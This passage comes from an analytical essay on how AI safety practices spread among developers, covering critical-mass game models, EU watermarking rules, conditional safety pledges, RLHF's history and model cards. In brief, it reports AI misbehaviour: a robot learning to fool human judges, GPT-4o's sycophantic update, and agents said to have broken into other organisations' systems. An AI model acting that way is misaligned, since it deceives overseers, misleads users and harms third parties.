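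Each developer therefore needs four others to adopt the technique before it will do so itself. No company wants to start when none of the others has, and none wants to stop once all six have adopted, so both outcomes are stable, although all six prefer universal adoption. The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar result at about the same time as Granovetter, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several equilibria as his main finding.

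A group of exactly four adopters is unstable. Each adopter has only three others with it and would do better to leave, while each of the two remaining companies would join four others and do better by adopting. The outcome depends on who moves first. A group of five is stable because each member has four others with it, and the last company would also do better to join. The critical mass is therefore five if companies can easily reverse their decisions.

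Real developers have different payoffs. If they differ only in their private benefit, b, the gain from adopting is b − 4 + 0.9n. Benefits of 4, 3.1, 2.2, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5 give the thresholds from 0 to 5 in the earlier example, assuming a developer adopts when it at least breaks even. Lowering the second developer's benefit from 3.1 to 3.0 raises its threshold to 2 and cuts the total from six adopters to one. No outsider could measure a company's private benefit that precisely, so the model is poor at predicting how many companies will adopt.

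### When abstainers benefit too

So far only adopters receive the shared benefit. Suppose instead that everyone does, as when safer AI models reduce the risk of a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. A developer now receives sn whether it adopts or not, so sn drops out of the comparison:

gain = b − k − d(N − 1 − n) = 0.4n − 3.

Even if all five rivals have adopted, a company loses 1 by joining them, because it receives 1.5 if it adopts and 2.5 if it abstains. Universal adoption is therefore unstable, since each company gains by free riding, even though every company would receive nothing if nobody adopted.

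The same problem can arise from competition alone. The original formula assumes that an abstainer doesn't gain what the adopters lose. If the abstainer takes 0.4 in business from each adopter, the gain from adopting falls to 0.5n − 3, which is negative even when n is 5. So when abstainers can take adopters' customers, a safety technique may have to be enforced, whereas otherwise confidence that the other companies will adopt it could be enough.

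### Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI-generated content is a good test of diffusion theory because its value to viewers depends on how many developers do it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of how someone made and edited a file. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself. Credentials can carry more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot usually loses them. The watermark survives more kinds of copying, but reading it requires a suitable detector.

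The table gives the chance that an unmarked image in a social media feed is AI-generated, assuming that half of the feed's images come from AI systems and that software detects every mark correctly.

| Share of AI images with a mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If half of all images are AI-generated, marking the first half of those reduces the chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated by 17 percentage points, and marking the next 40 percent reduces it by another 24. Each additional mark becomes more valuable as coverage rises, as one would expect of a technique with a critical mass. But viewers receive most of this value, whichever company made the image. Worse, a fake from a generator that doesn't mark its images becomes more convincing as other companies adopt marking, because people learn to trust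 unmarked images. Marking therefore resembles the free-riding version of the model more than the original one.

On that view, companies with a strong private reason should have marked content voluntarily while others waited, which roughly fits the record. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that leading AI companies' efforts were largely voluntary before August 2026. TikTok and Meta had introduced labels by then. Text is a more revealing case, because Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text only when a European duty took effect, and said that several other large providers were making the same change.

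Anthropic also said that the watermark would have no practical effect on quality and would not make the model more expensive to run. If so, a plausible reason for having waited is fear of losing customers to rivals that didn't watermark their text, since some people don't want others to know that they used AI. Anthropic pointed out that the practice would not be specific to Claude, which a company with that fear might want customers to know. It may equally have had no strong reason to watermark text until the law gave it one.

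Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply, and those that choose another way must demonstrate that it meets the law's requirements. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) adds that marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

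We don't know what share of AI-generated content now carries a mark. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos. The number of signatures can't be converted into a share of developers, because the code is also meant for companies that publish AI content. TikTok's total includes videos that creators labelled themselves, and we don't know how many AI videos TikTok missed.

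The law also leaves gaps that matter for critical mass. Uuk reports that watermarking harms the quality of very short texts and that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may be able to switch the marking off. Viewers may also be unable to detect the mark on an image. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) argues that a provider can comply in full while most people have no access to a detector. In that case, the public would receive little of the shared benefit even if every developer adopted marking.

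### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety promises include an explicit threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework said that the company might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer promised to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

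European officials call such provisions "marginal-risk" clauses, because they rest on the idea that one more unsafe model adds little danger once a rival has released one. The EU's AI Office discussed them with AI companies in July 2026 and said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

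A conditional promise is defensible. In the model, a lone adopter loses 3, and a company that keeps losing that much may eventually break an unconditional promise anyway. If the company states its threshold honestly, rivals also learn what would persuade it to continue.

However, the clause can make an agreement more fragile than the payoffs alone would make it. With the numbers used earlier, five adopters would all prefer to continue after the sixth left. But if each has promised to continue only while every rival does, one departure frees the other five from that promise. A company that invokes the clause may also be wrong about its rival's safeguards, because outsiders often can't inspect them.

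A developer that promises to act only if everyone else does may also never have to act. DigiconAsia reports that in June 2026, senior figures at Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would require several major developers in different countries to act together under common rules. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the engineering blog Tech Trenches, describes the company's position at the time as a pledge that applied only if every rival joined, and dismisses it as one that "never has to be kept".

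That criticism is logically too strong, but a simple calculation partly supports it. Suppose each of five rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of joining. The chance that all five join is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, while the chance that at least four join is 92 percent. A company that would be satisfied with four rivals therefore makes a pause much less likely by demanding five. Demanding all five may still be sensible if the rival that stays out is the one most likely to build a dangerous model.

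OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains a different conditional promise, under which a rival's progress would lead it to show more restraint instead of less. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

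In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

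The letter does not ask for a slowdown now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. This made it easier to sign, because people who disagree widely about when to slow down could still agree that the option should exist. We can learn little from the signatures about what would persuade any of the signatories to use that option.

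OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an outsider's early count of signatories as a share of staff, using staff totals from LinkedIn. The shares were 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Employees who agreed with the letter may also have had their own thresholds for signing something their employer might dislike, though the company's endorsement should have lowered those thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic.

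John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in the original model because a developer will adopt only if it expects four others to, and those four must likewise expect it to adopt. Private willingness isn't enough, so a public letter could help even if it changed nobody's opinion.

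Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests a less hopeful reading. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the others do, as in the free-riding version of the model, so common knowledge alone can't solve the problem. The letter's wording is consistent with both versions, since in both a company that slows down alone is worse off. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether a company would still race if it were certain that its rivals had slowed.

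Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for some of the lost time.

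Another part of the announcement comes closer to measuring a threshold. As Tech Trenches describes it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. If those figures reflect what the company thinks it can tolerate, slowing down is not the all-or-nothing choice that Granovetter's model assumes. A developer can adopt a mild version alone and save the stricter version for an agreement. Anthropic may also have proposed the longer period as a starting point for negotiation.

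### Ways to reach critical mass

The table compares four ways to get developers from no adoption to full adoption, using the invented payoffs.

| Method | What it changes | If only adopters benefit | If abstainers benefit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pledges | How many others a developer expects to adopt | Enough if each developer expects at least four others to comply | Not enough |
| Verification | How far developers trust the pledges | Can make pledges work | Works only if the others punish cheating |
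| Law | The penalty for abstaining | An expected penalty above 3 starts adoption, which then sustains itself | The penalty has to stay above 1, even with full adoption |
| Buyers' demands | The private benefit | A temporary push can be enough | The demand has to last |

Developers adopt pledges fastest. On 12 September 2026, Amodei's essay on embedded evaluators also called for a slower pace, and the four largest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Endorsing a slower pace is much easier for a company than slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down.

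A detailed pledge may also break competition law. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The features that would make a pledge credible to rivals can therefore also increase its legal risk. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, because US law on this point targets agreements.

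Verification matters because a pledge changes behaviour only if rivals believe it. Suppose all five rivals have pledged and each keeps its word with probability q. The expected gain from adopting is

0.9 × 5q − 3 = 4.5q − 3,

which is positive if q is above two-thirds. Raising trust from 60 to 80 percent changes the gain from −0.3 to 0.6. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accordingly treats embedded evaluators as the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. Anthropic's own delay illustrates the need. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, so rivals can't confirm that anything moved.

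If developers that don't adopt the technique also benefit from it, the expected gain from adopting is negative however much the developers trust one another. Verification can still help if the companies face the same choice every year and stop cooperating with any company that cheats. A developer that complies gets 1.5 a year, while one that cheats gets 2.5 in the first year and nothing afterwards. After two years, the compliant developer is ahead by 3 to 2.5. But this reasoning fails if a single year of cheating could give a company a permanent lead. Many supporters of pacing fear that automated AI research could do that, which is a strong reason to detect cheating within weeks.

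A law can work even where trust is low. Amodei argues in his second essay on pacing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a repost of an Axios article). The EU's marking rule is an example of such a law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It covers foreign companies whose systems produce content used in the EU, so a developer that wants European customers cannot avoid it by moving abroad. In the free-riding version of the model, though, lawmakers would have to keep enforcing the rule after everyone had complied.

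The United States has no such law for pacing. Ya Libnan notes that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models can't. In the model, k is a larger share of a small company's resources. A law could exempt small developers, but that would be risky if their models were as dangerous as the large ones. A national law would also do little to reassure a developer whose main worry is a rival in China.

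Buyers have an advantage over lawmakers because they can act on one company at a time. If no developer had adopted the technique in the original model, buyers would have to offer the first developer an extra 3, the second 2.1, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.3. The last two would join without an offer, and buyers could then withdraw their earlier offers because full adoption sustains itself. A government that bought only from developers with a particular safeguard might have this effect. So far, there is little evidence that customers have done this for AI safety. Amodei says competition for customers sometimes spreads responsible practices, but he puts more weight on competition for staff.

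### Could one large adopter be enough?

AI companies are not equally important, but counting adopters treats them as if they were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's example leads others to follow. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that almost every time a few have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. He adds that a leading company has more influence, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

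The model can account for this objection. Suppose the largest developer makes up four-fifths of the competition that each smaller one faces, so its adoption counts as four adoptions. Once it adopts, every smaller developer gains 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 by following, and critical mass is a single company. The large developer still needs a reason to go first. Amodei offers evidence of such a reason, but he heads the company that would benefit from his account, and a rival's interest in a technique is well short of adoption.

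How much one company can achieve alone also depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. If one company made 90 percent of AI images and marked them all, an ordinary viewer would learn a good deal from a missing mark, but a forger would use another generator. Pacing has the same weakness, since a leader that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up. One large adopter may be enough for a technique whose benefit grows with the share of AI use it covers, but not for one that fails as soon as a single capable developer refuses to adopt it.

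## How reinforcement learning from human feedback spread

Some safety techniques can spread without a critical mass of adopters, because a developer gains from them even if no rival follows. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it, but it also made language models much more useful to customers. By 2023, the most prominent chatbots relied on it. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether its spread made AI safer.

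### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text with what is likely to come next, so it may follow a question with another question. RLHF uses people's judgements to train the model to give better answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in code.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and first trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers using ordinary supervised learning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains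 36 of them.

OpenAI next fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to people's choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Chess ratings work in much the same way. During training, engineers adjust the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made.

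Those choices are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in the training data, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

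adjusted reward = score − β × ln(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A scores 1 point more than B, and β is 0.5. Training can raise the odds of A against B about 7.4-fold before the extra penalty, 0.5 × ln 7.4, reaches 1 and cancels A's advantage.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write that the penalty stops the model from giving the same kind of answer every time and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model has learned to score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows what a model wrote without the penalty in an experiment that used a mock measure of sentiment as the reward. Asked to continue a passage about a woman who loved a man, the model produced strings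 such as "easily easily easily!"

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the standard version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Earlier researchers had trained simpler systems on people's preferences. The main advance was reducing the feedback required, so that people judged less than 1 percent of the software's interactions with its environment.

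The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and linked its work to concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that don't match people's values. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A first attempt with a language model that year didn't look promising enough to scale up.

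In OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, completed in 2019, contractors and researchers judged quality differently. The contractors preferred summaries that copied from the original text. For their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues trained the contractors carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explained only part of their advantage.

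OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to handle its customers' requests. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The full-size InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which could have favoured InstructGPT, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

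In 2022, two rival laboratories published papers on assistants trained with RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, described Anthropic's assistant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* presented DeepMind's Sparrow, which could look up evidence with Google Search.

| Date | Developer | Use of RLHF |
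|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Games and simulated robots |
| September 2019 | OpenAI | First language models |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Summaries |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT, for paying customers |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Research assistant |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a research assistant |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, for the public |
| By July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | GPT-4, Claude, Bard, Llama 2-Chat |

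The last row comes mostly from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which calls RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. RLHF took almost five years to get from the first paper to InstructGPT, but only another sixteen months to reach the four companies in that row.

Meta also made the method easier for others to use. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the company's fine-tuning in detail so that others could build on it, and Meta released the models. *IterAlign* (2024) reports that the chat version used more than 1 million human annotations, which few small teams could have collected. Free software libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL provided code for the training steps, but not the annotators. Meta also released versions without RLHF, so not all of its own published models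 used the method.

### What developers changed

Adopters modified RLHF almost as soon as it spread, which diffusion theory calls re-invention. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with those of an AI model that follows written principles. This reduced the need for human labour, but people still had to choose the principles.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the separate reward model. In the ideal solution to the penalised training problem, the gap between two scores is

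a − b = β × ln(R),

where R is the factor by which training has changed the odds of answer A against answer B. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(people prefer A to B) = R^β / (1 + R^β).

The formula no longer contains the scores, so engineers can adjust the language model directly until its own probabilities fit people's choices. With R at 7.4 and β at 0.5, the formula gives 73 percent, the same as before. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes further variants, including one that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each answer instead of a comparison.

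A more radical change is to have a program check answers and reward the correct ones. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. This avoids the noise in human judgements, but it doesn't work for assessing whether a condolence letter is tactful.

| Method | What judges the answers | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
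| Original RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | An AI model following written principles | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | People or an AI model | No | No |
| Automatically checked answers | A program | No | Yes |

Whether RLHF is still in use depends on which of its parts are essential. Casper and colleagues require human feedback, a reward model and a step that optimises the language model against that reward model. By that definition, a developer that switches to direct preference optimisation has replaced RLHF. If the essential part is learning from people's preferences, the developer has only modified RLHF, which diffusion theory calls reinvention.

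OpenAI was still using a recognisable version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

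The evidence from 2026 is less specific. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning that summer after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so both still relied on it. But a company can run reinforcement learning entirely on automatically checked answers, so the pauses don't show how much of the reward still came from human judgements.

### Which attributes fit the record

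Relative advantage is the best-supported explanation for the spread of RLHF, which gave developers answers that people preferred and took little extra computing. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the supervised step for the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. Those two steps total about 1.8 percent of the pre-training computing, not counting wages. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests, a loss known as the alignment tax, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. They observed that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

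Compatibility was fairly high because RLHF, like refusal training, starts from a finished pre-trained model. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the programming ability of models already trained on code, and that they could combine it with summarisation training without harming either. The main mismatch was organisational, because a software company had to recruit and supervise many people to judge text.

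RLHF is also complex, which should have slowed its adoption. The 2020 version used four large networks: the model in training, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable and used a 6-billion-parameter one instead. Developers adopted RLHF anyway, which fits the idea that organisations tolerate complexity when the advantage is large enough. The interest in direct preference optimisation suggests that developers would have preferred a simpler method.

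Small trials of RLHF were easy to run but could mislead developers, which Rogers's account of trialability doesn't anticipate. Anthropic found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, while its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. A developer that tried the technique only on a small model could have concluded that the alignment tax was severe. OpenAI's disappointing experiment in 2017 may have been a similar case, though its model also used an older design.

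Observability is harder to judge, because users could see what ChatGPT, an RLHF-trained assistant, could do but not how much of its quality came from RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. But it also had a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3, had a convenient chat window and was free.

All of these judgements are made in hindsight. RLHF is a single technique that succeeded, and with enough effort one can find favourable attributes in any technique that succeeded.

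### Other reasons it may have spread

ChatGPT's commercial success alone could explain the later adoptions. Rivals may have copied its published recipe without knowing which part mattered. According to Bai and colleagues, Google's earlier conversational model LaMDA used supervised methods and absolute ratings instead of reinforcement learning. By mid-2023, Casper and colleagues listed Google's Bard among the models trained with RLHF. The timing is consistent with Google responding to ChatGPT, but it could equally have been responding to the InstructGPT results or to DeepMind's own work.

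Anthropic and DeepMind had published RLHF assistants before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have been copying it. Staff connections are a better explanation. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper at OpenAI and Anthropic's 2022 paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before joining Anthropic. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later co-led the InstructGPT team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, later moved to DeepMind.

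The evidence that people carried the idea with them is stronger here than for frontier safety frameworks, because several of them had worked on RLHF before they moved. The first three adopters were therefore hardly independent. DeepMind had helped to invent the technique and Anthropic employed some of its inventors, so their use of it is weak evidence that outsiders found it attractive, and Meta's adoption is better evidence.

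RLHF might also have spread because developers had no equally good alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop after the supervised step. OpenAI's contractors preferred the RLHF models, but those models had learned from rankings of 33,000 further sets of answers as well as from the example answers, so the comparison doesn't show that rankings are a better use of the same amount of human work. Supervised learning could produce a usable chatbot. Vicuna's developers made one by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, and *IterAlign* treats Vicuna as a strong base model.

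Staff connections probably best explain the method's spread in 2022, and ChatGPT's success its spread in 2023. Neither explains very well why developers kept investing in new versions of the method afterwards, which they would have had less reason to do if it had brought them no benefit.

### Did a safety technique spread, or a product technique?

The inventors were fairly clearly motivated by concerns about misaligned AI. The 2017 and 2020 papers both cite these concerns, and Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people.

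It was less clear that customers were receiving a safety technique. During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent versus 41 percent). It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that request. When prompted for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's because it followed instructions better.

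Anthropic used a similar method but added comparisons about harm. Its models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on comparisons about both helpfulness and harm. RLHF trains a model to do what the judges reward, so how much safety it provides depends on who the judges are and what they are asked. The table of adopters is therefore evidence that RLHF spread, but not that training against harm did.

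Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, arguing that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study harder problems productively. This is partly because most people won't take an objection to RLHF seriously until somebody has tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF eventually, and that its commercial effect was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He rejected the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

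Christiano's critics thought he had underestimated the commercial effect. One argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic guessed that it had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought the whole ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by perhaps a few days.

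The numbers on both sides are guesses. Christiano believed that a chatbot trained only on good example dialogues would have been about as successful. His critics replied that RLHF is much better at preventing answers that embarrass a company. They pointed to the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which they suspected Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, which would make the chatbot weak evidence for the advantage of RLHF.

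Some critics argued instead that if companies needed RLHF for their products anyway, safety researchers should have left it to them and worked on the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. Christiano replied that having RLHF earlier let researchers start on those problems sooner. But if RLHF would have arrived a year or two later without them, the safety researchers who developed it deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making chatbots better behaved.

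### What people reward

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into those that better practice could solve and those that would remain. Problems with careless or biased judges are mostly in the first group. The second includes tasks that are too difficult for people to judge. In one study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even when they had unlimited time.

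Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. In an example from the same paper, people always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 in 40 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 60 percent, when they overlook B's merit. They value B at 4 on average but choose A in 60 percent of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model would therefore score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and training would push the language model towards A.

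Models can also learn to win approval in ways that don't help anyone. In another experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a robotic hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, because the people judging it couldn't tell this from a real grasp. Similarly, a chatbot can win approval by sounding confident when it is wrong or by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though models show it before RLHF too.

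OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

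The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That assessment was early, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the button signal may not have caused most of the problem.

Before the launch, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores on standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI discontinued the update but kept using reinforcement learning.

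### Techniques with nothing to sell

RLHF spread because it helped the companies that adopted it as well as their users. In the payoff formula used earlier for groups of developers, the private benefit, b, was larger than the direct cost, k, so a developer gained from adopting it whatever its rivals did. We can't learn from this case how to spread a technique whose private benefit is close to zero, and anyone who cites it as proof that good safety research gets adopted is generalising from an unusually favourable example.

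The spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback offers some practical lessons. OpenAI and Anthropic published data as well as results, which let others try the method without collecting all the data themselves. OpenAI's engineers also worked to reduce the loss of performance, or "alignment tax", and mostly succeeded. Other safety techniques could benefit from the same work, but a low alignment tax is not enough to ensure adoption. Watermarking Claude's text had almost no tax by Anthropic's own account, yet the company waited for a legal requirement.

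The adoption of the precautions that RLHF requires may be a better guide to how unprofitable techniques spread than the adoption of RLHF itself. Researchers had documented sycophancy by 2022, and OpenAI had research projects on related problems. Yet OpenAI's launch process still had no specific test for sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT. OpenAI began to add one after it withdrew the update.

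## How model cards and system cards spread

Model cards and system cards have spread widely, and California law now requires very similar documents from frontier developers. But developers can easily adopt documentation in name only, because a model works just as well without it. A developer that publishes a poor document gets no warning like the one OpenAI got with the flattering version of GPT-4o, when it knew within two days that something was wrong.

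### Results for each group of people

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works. They wanted to catch the kinds of failures that people had previously discovered only after release. For example, commercial face recognition software had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many mistakes with groups such as darker-skinned women.

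The proposal's main recommendation was to report results separately for each group of people, because an average can hide a serious failure. In an invented example, a face detector misses 1 percent of 9,500 faces, but 20 percent of another 500 that belong to darker-skinned women. It misses 95 + 100 = 195 of the 10,000 faces, so its developer could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors in which judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were men.

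The paper includes a filled-in card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section of the card | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018 by adapting a face recognition network |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
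| Factors | Results by age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting might also matter |
| Metrics | Four kinds of error rate |
| Evaluation data | Test photos from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces |
| Training data | Other photos from CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each age and gender group and for their combinations, with confidence intervals |
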